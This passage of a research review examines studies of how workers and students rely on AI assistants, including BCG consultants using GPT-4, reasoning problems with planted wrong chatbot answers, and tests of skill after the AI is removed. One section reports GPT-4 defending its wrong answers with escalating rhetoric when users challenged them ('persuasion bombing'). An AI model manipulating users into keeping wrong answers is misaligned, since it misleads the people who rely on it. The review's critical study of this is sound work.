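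But these are inferences from what the consultants typed and what they said afterwards. The experiment measured their unassisted performance before they used GPT-4, but not afterwards. Those with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the case on average, which is very little time to deepen or lose a professional skill. A Centaur who asks for the growth formula may have forgotten it by the following week. Some Cyborgs came to believe wrong answers after long exchanges, so even if they learned something about prompting, they had not learned when to distrust the model. Missing the practice in one more case would hardly affect an experienced Self-Automator, but it could matter a good deal to a new consultant who worked this way every week. Researchers have to test people later without the AI to find out, as other experiments have done.

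The comparison of accuracy has a different weakness. The consultants chose their own way of working, and good analysts may be more inclined to work as Centaurs because they trust their own analysis and need less help. They would then have been more accurate however they used GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who had solved the baseline case without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the Kleding case right, while those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely. Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage Centaur behaviour where accuracy matters most. That advice assumes that the behaviour produced the accuracy, and testing this would require assigning people to different ways of working.

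The consultants also differed in training, since only 125 of the 244 had received the videos and documents showing effective ways to prompt GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues nevertheless write that the consultants had no differing instructions about how to work with the AI. The training could well have encouraged some of the Cyborgs' habits, such as giving GPT-4 a role to play. It may also have encouraged copying. According to the working paper, consultants who had the training kept more of GPT-4's text in their answers to the shoe assignment. Those who copied more also scored better there, because GPT-4 was good at the task, but the same habit would have led to worse answers on the Kleding case.

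The 27% share of Self-Automators may be higher or lower than the share in ordinary work. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were diligent, motivated and aware that they were being studied, and that copying and pasting is much more widespread in many other organisations. But Kleding is fictional, and a consultant whose real client might call with questions about the memo has more reason to understand it. Lifshitz also warns that self-automation can lead over time to people's jobs being automated, and Candelon and colleagues urge companies to detect employees who are "sliding toward full automation". The researchers observed each person only once, so the experiment provides no evidence of such a slide. A Self-Automator may have drifted into the habit over months of using ChatGPT, or may have worked that way from the first day.

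### Arguing with the model

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a companion paper by Randazzo and several of the same colleagues, examines what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's answers. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, describe it as a study of 72 consultants, while Skills4Good AI, a training organisation, refers to 244 consultants and 132 attempts at validation. The figures are consistent if 72 of the 244 challenged the model, a little under twice each on average. In that case, seven in ten consultants, including at least half of the Cyborgs, never challenged an answer in the chat.

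The consultants who did challenge GPT-4 asked it to check its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or told it directly that they disagreed. It generally responded by arguing harder for its original answer, a behavior the researchers call "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the replies combined appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. A summary of the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Validating LLM Output?*, adds that the replies could also overwhelm the consultant with unrequested data and analysis.

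Skills4Good AI reports that the pattern held in all 132 attempts. The lack of exceptions suggests that the category is broad. If a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify a figure, any useful reply will contain reasons and probably more figures, which a researcher could count as escalating persuasion. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, makes a similar objection. He thinks the model was imitating how people respond when told to validate their answer, as its makers designed it to do.

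Downes also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and suggests that a business student might equally have defended a different choice to a professor. The control group makes this less convincing, because nearly 85% of the consultants without AI independently chose the brand that the designers considered right. This shows that people who worked through the material mostly agreed on what it implied, though it doesn't prove that the investment would have paid off. His remaining complaint, that the study used a model from 2023, is fair, since current assistants may not respond to objections the way GPT-4 did.

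Even so, there is a reason why questioning a model can leave people more convinced of a wrong answer, and it does not depend on rhetorical tricks. Suppose a consultant thinks there is a 60% chance that GPT-4 has picked the right brand. She asks whether it is sure, and it stands by its answer. If it would stand by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, her confidence should rise only to 61%:

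(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 0.61

In practice it may rise much further. She now has a page of new arguments for that brand and none for the others, unless she works them out herself. She also feels that she has checked the answer, so she has less reason to keep doubting it. A model that changed its answer after every objection would be no better as a check, because it would drop right answers as readily as wrong ones.

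Challenging GPT-4 in the chat therefore counts as verification only if the person brings in evidence or reasoning from outside the chat. In the Kleding case, that evidence was in the interview notes, which every consultant had. Consultants could find the details GPT-4 had overlooked by rereading the notes, whereas asking GPT-4 to check its own work meant relying again on the source of the mistake. This may partly explain why Centaurs did better, since they did their analysis outside the chat and could compare GPT-4's statements with it.

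It is uncertain how much harm the challenges did. Candelon and colleagues write that confident justifications of wrong answers "sometimes" convinced Cyborgs, but they do not give a number. They also do not compare consultants who challenged GPT-4 with similar consultants who accepted its first reply. The logs therefore support the view that asking a model to defend its answer is a poor way to test it, but they do not show that people would do better not to ask. Lifshitz goes further, telling MIT Sloan that the entire practice of keeping a human in the loop, where a person reviews what an AI produces, is compromised. That conclusion is too broad, because a reviewer can check the AI's work against the original documents without asking the AI anything.

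## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

When an AI assistant gives a right answer, a person who checks it carefully and a person who copies it without reading submit the same thing. An observer can tell them apart only when the answer is wrong, because the careful person may then reject it. The Kleding case relied on this, but GPT-4 tended to get the case wrong for everyone, so nobody could compare how consultants treated good and bad advice on the same question. Other researchers have planted errors in randomly chosen answers, so that any difference in how people respond comes from the advice rather than the problem. Their results also stay relevant longer than findings about what a particular model could do. However, these experiments contain far more errors than most people encounter at work.

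### Reasoning problems with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05.

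Participants with AI could open a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. It sounded confident even when it was wrong. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves.

The main experiment took place in a laboratory, where 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

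The table gives the share of problems that people solved in this experiment and in a later one that added money and feedback. The columns for people with AI include problems on which they never opened the chatbot.

| Condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

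About half of the chatbot's answers in the laboratory were wrong, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it. The difference in confidence was larger. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, and those who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. When Shaw and Nave later asked about confidence after every problem, participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

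People who are unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people decline less often when they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

Another experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the problems when it was right, which more than made up for the lost time. When it was wrong, they solved only 12%, well below the 33% who were right without it.

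Across all the experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more easily misled. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking, or scored well on a short intelligence test, were harder to mislead.

### Money and feedback

The later experiment had 450 participants. About half of them received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the rate of rejecting wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. They also accepted right advice slightly more often (92% instead of 88%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

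Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender without removing it. But people given both also did better on the problem they worked on without AI, as the table shows. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without the money and feedback and by about 19 points with them. People given the money and feedback rejected more of the bad advice, but they were also more accurate without AI, so their accuracy had further to fall. The accuracy figures for working alone come from one problem per person, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people how unreliable the chatbot was.

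### Offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave use these results to distinguish two ways of relying on AI. In strategic offloading, a person hands over part of the work but keeps reasoning about it, and fits the AI's output into that reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer without forming their own judgement, and gives up responsibility for the answer as well as the effort of reaching it. Shaw and Nave's "offloading" is narrower than Risko and Gilbert's, which would cover both.

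To measure surrender and offloading, the researchers looked at every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. They counted following the answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the problem correctly as offloading. Surrender made up 73% of cases and offloading 20%. In the other 7%, people rejected the answer but still got the problem wrong. With money and feedback, surrender fell to 58% and offloading rose to 37%. Time pressure reduced offloading to 6%.

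The 73% is probably too high as a measure of surrender in this sense, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people often think of by themselves. Someone may decide that the ball costs 10 cents, ask the chatbot, and get the same answer. She still counts as having surrendered, although she had already formed her own judgement. In the laboratory, people who received wrong advice followed it 80% of the time, so at most 20% of their answers can have been right. People with no AI solved 46% of the problems. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done as well without it, then in at least a quarter of cases the bad advice led them to miss a problem they would have solved. In many of the other cases, they might have been wrong anyway.

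The label "offloading" fits poorly too, because a person who rejects a wrong answer and works out the right one has done the reasoning herself, which is closer to verification. The method also excludes every case in which the chatbot was right, although people can surrender to a right answer just as easily.

Some researchers have recorded more directly whether people check answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier studies with planted errors, including one in which people answering trivia questions could either take a model's confident answer or look the answer up themselves. Researchers can observe that choice even when the model is right, but they can't observe people checking an answer in their heads.

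### Repeated use, with and without feedback

Shaw and Nave observed each person once and did not test whether people surrender more as they keep using an AI. As evidence that people do, Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment that Bauer, Nofer and colleagues first described in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (2022) and later published as *The Dependency Dilemma* (2026).

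The 291 participants played an online investment game with twelve sets of five rounds. In each round, they chose between a bond that always paid 2 units and a stock that paid either 4 or nothing. Four fictional experts predicted what the stock would do. Their reliability depended on a hidden state of the economy, which could change between sets, but the underlying pattern stayed the same. Participants saw the result after every round and could gradually work out which experts to believe. During the first six sets, 149 of them also saw the prediction of a machine-learning system. It was right about 85% of the time, as the researchers had told them in the instructions. The researchers then withdrew the system without warning. The other 142 participants never had it.

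People who had the system made the better choice 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others. After it was withdrawn, they did worse than the others, at 61.9% compared with 65.1%. This gap was clearest in the first two sets without the system and had almost closed by the last one. Over the whole game, those who started with the system still made more good choices.

The evidence of drift comes from the first half. From one set to the next, participants became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to override a prediction and about 2 points less likely to override a wrong one, which adds up to declines of about 8 and 10 points over six sets. The decline for wrong predictions just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), though Kuhn and colleagues report it without qualification.

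Following the system more improved participants' results, even though they got no better at spotting its mistakes. They chose well only 72% of the time, whereas someone who always followed the system would have done so about 85% of the time. They overrode roughly a fifth of its predictions, and the published averages imply that about four in five of those overrides rejected a correct prediction. They had little chance of knowing when the system was wrong, since it drew on the same experts' opinions that they were reading.

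People missed practice at reading the experts while they followed the system, which explains why they did worse at first without it and then caught up. Nobody had any skill at this game beforehand, so this was a delay in learning a new skill. Testing whether experienced people lose a skill after relying on a chatbot needs different experiments.

Bauer and colleagues also compared people according to whether the system's first prediction happened to be wrong. Those who saw an early mistake overrode 26% of later predictions, compared with 20% for everyone else. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as relying on the system substantially less, which overstates a difference of about 6 points. After the withdrawal, the people who had seen an early mistake chose well more often, 65% of the time compared with 61%, but there were only about 18 of them, so the difference could be chance.

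The game took participants about half an hour, and the system they used gave a prediction with no explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested repeated use of a chatbot instead. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

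Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation were less likely to adopt a chatbot's answer if it had been wrong before. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose chatbot had been right all four previous times adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose chatbot had been wrong all four times. In a second group of students, who received no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

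A further experiment used a harder test, in which the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the last question, the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% of students when it had always been right before and 48% when it had always been wrong, a difference that could be chance. With feedback, it persuaded 67% when it had always been right and 21% when it had always been wrong. Discussion made students more likely to accept the wrong answer. The chatbot persuaded 42% of them in conversation overall, but only 17% when it simply stated its answer.

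Students' reliance on the chatbot started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. Without feedback, reliance showed no consistent change over the conversations. With feedback, the share of students who gave in when the chatbot disagreed with them rose from 80% to 95% over four conversations if the chatbot was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong.

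These results fit those of Bauer and colleagues better than they first appear to. Bauer's participants also received feedback after every round, which showed that the system was usually right. In both experiments, people relied more on an adviser when they saw evidence that it was good, while repeated use without such evidence changed little. The drift in the investment game may therefore have been participants simply learning how good the system was. But the students' five conversations, which averaged little more than a minute each, are too few and too short to rule out a habit that forms over months.

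### Workers' reports of critical thinking

Students solving puzzles have little expertise and little at stake, but experts can also follow bad advice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews a study in which wrong AI advice led both novice physicians and experienced radiologists to make more wrong diagnoses than they did with no advice. It also reviews a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool became less engaged, deferred to the tool and stopped improving.

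The main evidence on a wider range of work is a survey reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). The survey collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers who used AI tools at least once a week. The workers described when they had thought critically while using AI, and whether the tool had changed the effort this took.

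People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability reported more, and PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools* adds that they felt this thinking took more effort. The workers' accounts suggest that AI shifts their thinking towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into their work and overseeing the task. In this report's terms, they delegated some of the reasoning but still judged the result themselves.

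The two associations do not show that confidence causes people to think more or less. A worker may trust an AI with a routine email and also think the email needs no critical thought. Her confidence and lack of scrutiny would then both come from the task. Experience could also produce the pattern, because someone who has checked 50 similar answers and found them all correct has good reason to trust the tool and to check it less.

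Similar patterns appeared in how people behaved in the experiments. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice more often if they trusted AI, and the students in the study by Jones and colleagues were harder to persuade when they had been confident in their own answers. This makes the survey more believable, although confidence gave only partial protection, since some students abandoned the right answers they were surest of.

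Self-reports are a weak measure of how much people think, because someone who let the AI make a judgement may not remember that there was one to make. Reports can also differ from behaviour, as with the students without feedback, who rated the always-wrong chatbot as making more errors than the always-right one but followed both about equally in the last conversation. The survey also asked each worker about examples from one period, so we cannot tell from it whether anyone's habits had changed.

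### When checking pays

Much of this behaviour looks careless because the researchers made the AI's errors so common. People whose assistant is nearly always right may have better uses for their time than checking it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) adds that rejecting good advice, which researchers have studied less, can do as much harm as accepting bad advice.

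Whether to check depends on how likely an error is, what it would cost and how long the check takes. Suppose an assistant supplies figures for reports and is right 95% of the time. A check takes 6 minutes and always finds an error if there is one, in which case correcting it takes no extra time. An error that slips through costs an hour to put right. The expected cost of accepting an answer unchecked is then:

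0.05 × 60 minutes = 3 minutes

That is half the cost of a check, so it is better not to check. If the figure goes to a client and an error would cost ten hours, the expected cost rises to 30 minutes, and checking is clearly worthwhile. In general, a check pays when

chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of the check

Checking this assistant's answers is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than two hours, which is 20 times as long as a check takes. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, an error would have to waste more than ten hours, or 100 times as long as a check. A sensible person would therefore check less as the assistant improved. A researcher counting the checks would record a drift towards delegation, even though the person had applied the same rule throughout.

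Checking answers can also add errors. Suppose five out of 100 answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also "corrects" 5% of the right ones. She fixes three errors and adds almost five, so the total rises from five to almost seven. Participants in the investment game had this problem, and most of their overrides made things worse.

But an average of 95% can hide large differences between answers. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers involve unusual accounts and contain four of the five errors. With an error costing an hour, the three possible policies compare as follows:

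| Policy for 100 answers | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Check everything | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Check the 20 unusual ones | 120 | 60 | 180 |

The best policy is to check the risky fifth of the answers, even though a calculation based on the average would favour checking none. To follow this policy, a person has to understand the work well enough to recognise which answers are risky. She can delegate most of the calculations and still decide which answers to check. A programmer who approves a coding agent's routine steps without reading them may be following a similar policy or may have stopped paying attention, and the record of approvals would look the same in both cases.

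She also has to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong, and people learn this poorly from conversation alone, as the students without feedback showed. Occasional checks can provide that feedback, so they may be worth making even when each one takes more time than it saves. If the assistant's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 80%, she would have only about a 1% chance of finding no errors in 20 randomly chosen checks. Those checks would take two hours, which is not much time for an assistant that someone uses every day.

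This reasoning excuses some of the participants who followed wrong advice. In the laboratory, Shaw and Nave paid nothing extra for right answers, and the chatbot was right about half the time, roughly as often as people were without it. The defence is weaker for participants who were paid for right answers and given feedback. Working alone, they solved 64% of the problems, and the feedback gave them a chance to notice that the chatbot did worse. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time.

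The calculation also leaves out what people learn from checking. The printer firm's expert can reasonably accept a routine price comparison without going through it. The novice could learn how to make such a comparison by working through it, so checking could be worth his time even if the assistant almost never made a mistake.

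## Experiments in which the AI is taken away

To find out how an AI assistant affects what people learn from their work, researchers have to test how well people work without it. In experiments on this question, researchers randomly give some participants an AI for a set of tasks while the others work alone. They then remove the AI, give everyone the same further tasks, and compare the two groups' performance. Bauer and colleagues' investment game used this design, but with a prediction system instead of a chatbot.

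These experiments need a comparison group that never had the AI, because almost everyone does worse just after losing an assistant than just before. Suppose people solve 95% of problems with an AI and 70% once it is taken away. If those who always worked alone also solve 70%, using the AI had no effect on unaided performance. If they solve 80%, using the AI lowered it by 10 points, and if they solve 60%, people learned from using the AI.

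Scores achieved with AI help are a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. The first group's assisted scores overestimated their later solo performance, while the second group's earlier scores underestimated theirs because they were still improving. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI did not necessarily cause the difference in solo performance between the groups.

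### Fractions and reading comprehension

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading questions like those in American college admissions tests. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot for the last three problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody's pay depended on being right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

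In the fraction experiments, people given the chatbot solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had it. The table shows the results for the last three problems, when everyone worked alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
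| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, leaving more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took alone. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and a 6-point gap is about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

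Giving up explains only part of the gap. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so one can calculate the share of attempted problems that people solved. In the second experiment, this was about 79% for people who had lost the chatbot and about 83% for those who had never had it.

Recent practice is a likelier explanation for the difference between the groups than people forgetting how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just practised, and many of the others had not. One of the three final problems was a repeat from earlier in the session. The people without AI had already worked on it and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, whereas many in the other group had probably copied the answer from the chatbot.

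Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the skipping, but tested neither. People who have seen problems solved in seconds may find ordinary effort more tiresome, and people who never struggle may not learn what they can do. Participants also had nothing to gain by persisting, unlike someone who needs the answer for a meeting.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, participants who had been offered the chatbot reported how they had used it. The change column compares each group's final score with its pretest score.

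| Main use of the chatbot | People | Solved at the end | Change from pretest | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Not used | 37 (12%) | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Never had it (control group) | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

The pretest problems were easier than most of the final ones, so the control group's change of +1 is a better baseline than zero. People who asked for answers did much worse than that baseline. People who asked for hints improved by 5 points, but with 82 people that could easily be chance. They started about 5 points below the control group, which had no AI, and finished level with it. Hints therefore did them no visible harm, but this doesn't show that hints taught them anything.

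This is roughly where one would expect the boundary between delegation and augmentation. Someone who asks what a common denominator is still has to solve the problem, while someone who asks for the answer hands over the reasoning. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may differ in patience or interest from those who asked for answers.

The 37 people who didn't use the chatbot did much the same thing as the control group and had scored about the same on the pretest, yet they finished 12 points ahead. They can't have learned fractions from a chatbot they didn't use, so they must have been more able or more determined in some way that three easy pretest problems did not pick up. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

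Random assignment shows that access to the chatbot lowered the average score by about 6 points, but it does not show whose scores fell. If only the answer-seekers were affected, they lost about 10 points each, since 61% of 10 is roughly 6. The figures also fit a loss of about 7 points for everyone who used the chatbot, whether for answers or hints. In that case, the hint-seekers would have scored about 83% without it and the answer-seekers about 72%, and the gap would come from differences between the people rather than from how they used the chatbot. The hint-seekers' slightly lower pretest score makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

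To settle whether the kind of help matters, researchers need to assign some people hints and others answers. Yao describes a trial in high-school mathematics that came close to this. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface earned 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades on later exams without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, but their exam grades did not suffer. This is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, but it comes from teenagers learning mathematics, not people at work.

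### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Workers often have to learn something new to finish a job, and may care more about finishing than about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this situation with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a routine that retrieves records and handles missing ones. All could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

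According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The programmers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. That figure may understate the benefit, because four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

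The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors while working, compared with one for programmers with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from fixing their errors. That is plausible, because some of these errors arise only from misunderstanding how Trio works.

The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI into six patterns.

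| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
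| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The last two groups did about as well as programmers without AI, so the way they used it seems to have neither helped nor hurt their learning. Only the two people who questioned the AI about its code did clearly better, and that is too few to support advice. Reverse causation is also possible, since someone who already half understands the subject can get by on conceptual questions, while someone who is lost is more likely to keep pasting in errors.

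Whether programmers pasted the AI's code or typed it out themselves made no notable difference to their scores. This is a problem for any test that measures delegation by who performed the steps, because the typists did more of the work without understanding it better. The logs of the two programmers who scored 86% would also look like the delegators' logs until the two started asking questions.

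Four programmers delegated more as the session went on. They asked the AI one or two questions during the first task, but by the second they had handed over all the coding, and they failed to master that task's concepts. The instructions to work as fast as possible may have encouraged this, though most of the other programmers, who had the same instructions, did not make this shift. Some participants who had AI wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

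Testing people without AI is also difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some after an explicit warning. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their online participants not to use other AI tools, so some of the scores they counted as unassisted may have come from people who used AI.

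### A business problem and its cause

Taking the AI away does not always reveal a loss of skill. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information about a business problem. They had to write a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Those with an assistant based on GPT-4.1 wrote much better replies, and people with less education gained the most.

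Immediately afterwards, everyone had to work without AI to explain the root cause of the problem and answer questions about the case. People who had used the assistant did no worse than people who had not. Among the less educated, those who had used it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile.

Money may partly explain why these results differ from Liu and colleagues'. Participants in Argentina could earn up to about $18 for good work on the task and the follow-up together, so they had a reason to keep trying. The follow-up also covered the case they had just worked on, so a person could have learned the cause from the assistant's reply and repeated it, which is easier than diagnosing a new problem.

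People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they put in much effort themselves. But even on this easier follow-up test, they did substantially better only if they had also stayed engaged with the task. Cruces and colleagues did not assign people to be engaged, so this difference may reflect how conscientious the participants already were.

### Copied and collaborative writing

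*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* in which researchers recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management for two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, the researchers told some participants to write by hand, some to develop their own ideas with an AI, and some to copy and paste the AI's text. Everyone wrote the second without AI. After each task, participants rated how they felt about the work.

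People who copied from the AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than people who wrote without it. Their sense that the work was meaningful and their confidence that they could do it without AI were each nearly 10% lower. People who collaborated with the AI gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote without it. The low ownership is unsurprising because the copiers were told to submit text they had not written. The loss of confidence is more interesting because it persisted after they wrote the second text themselves.

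Copying also brought up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than writing without AI. When the copiers had to write for themselves, both fell sharply, and their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written without AI both times. The collaborators did not have the same drop.

People could come to copy more over time if they enjoy copying and then find writing for themselves less pleasant than it used to be. The participants couldn't choose to copy in the second task, so we don't know how many would have done it again. The ratings also measure how people felt, not how well they wrote. Someone who had copied may have been less satisfied with a good text of their own because the AI's had been better. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, expects passive use to erode employees' confidence in the long term, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes.

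### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and do not know whether the effect would last until the next day. Longer studies are harder to interpret. In one, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. They judged claims better with its help, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the decline may have been due to boredom.

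Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* covers a much longer period, 2018 to 2025, using the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Nobody recorded who used AI, so Yao infers it from a pattern that AI-assisted practice would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Some of these programmers reached the finals of one of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

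Among programmers who had not reached those finals, a stronger pattern was associated with slower progress. Those one standard deviation higher on the pattern gained 18 fewer points on the site's skill rating, a difference of about 6% of the average gain. The link was strongest among people who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, and too weak to distinguish from zero among the finalists. At the university contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted furthest towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems (about 0.16 more, where the average was 4.8).

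Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and the qualifying rounds remove the first group. The result would then fit the contrast between answers and hints, over years instead of minutes. But this interpretation rests on a chain of inferences. The change in practice did not coincide with the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, and it was larger on fairly hard problems than on the easy ones where AI should have helped most. When Yao included less active users, the finalists' ratings also showed a significant negative link. The positive contest result comes from only 67 recent entrants, each of whom shared a score with two teammates. Codeforces ratings are also an imperfect measure of unassisted skill, because nobody checks whether contestants use AI.

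In the records, established users did not noticeably change how they practised when ChatGPT came out. The average changed mainly because newer users practised differently.

### Results for experienced workers

Like the players of the investment game, most of these participants were learning or improving a skill, so the results are more about slower learning than about losing an established skill. An accountant who stops doing reconciliations by hand after 15 years has far more experience to draw on than someone who has never done one.

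A three-month trial with patent lawyers suggests that expertise can help people learn from AI. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes a plan to give two-thirds of the participants an AI drafting tool and training in how to use it. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part. In a later task without AI, those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think that people may need some expertise before they can gain lasting skill from AI assistance.

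If the final sample kept the planned proportions, only about 44 lawyers worked without the tool, so the groups compared by seniority are small. But the trial was randomised and followed working professionals for three months, and those who used the tool did better on average at the unassisted task. This is evidence against the idea that regular use of AI necessarily weakens experienced people's skills.

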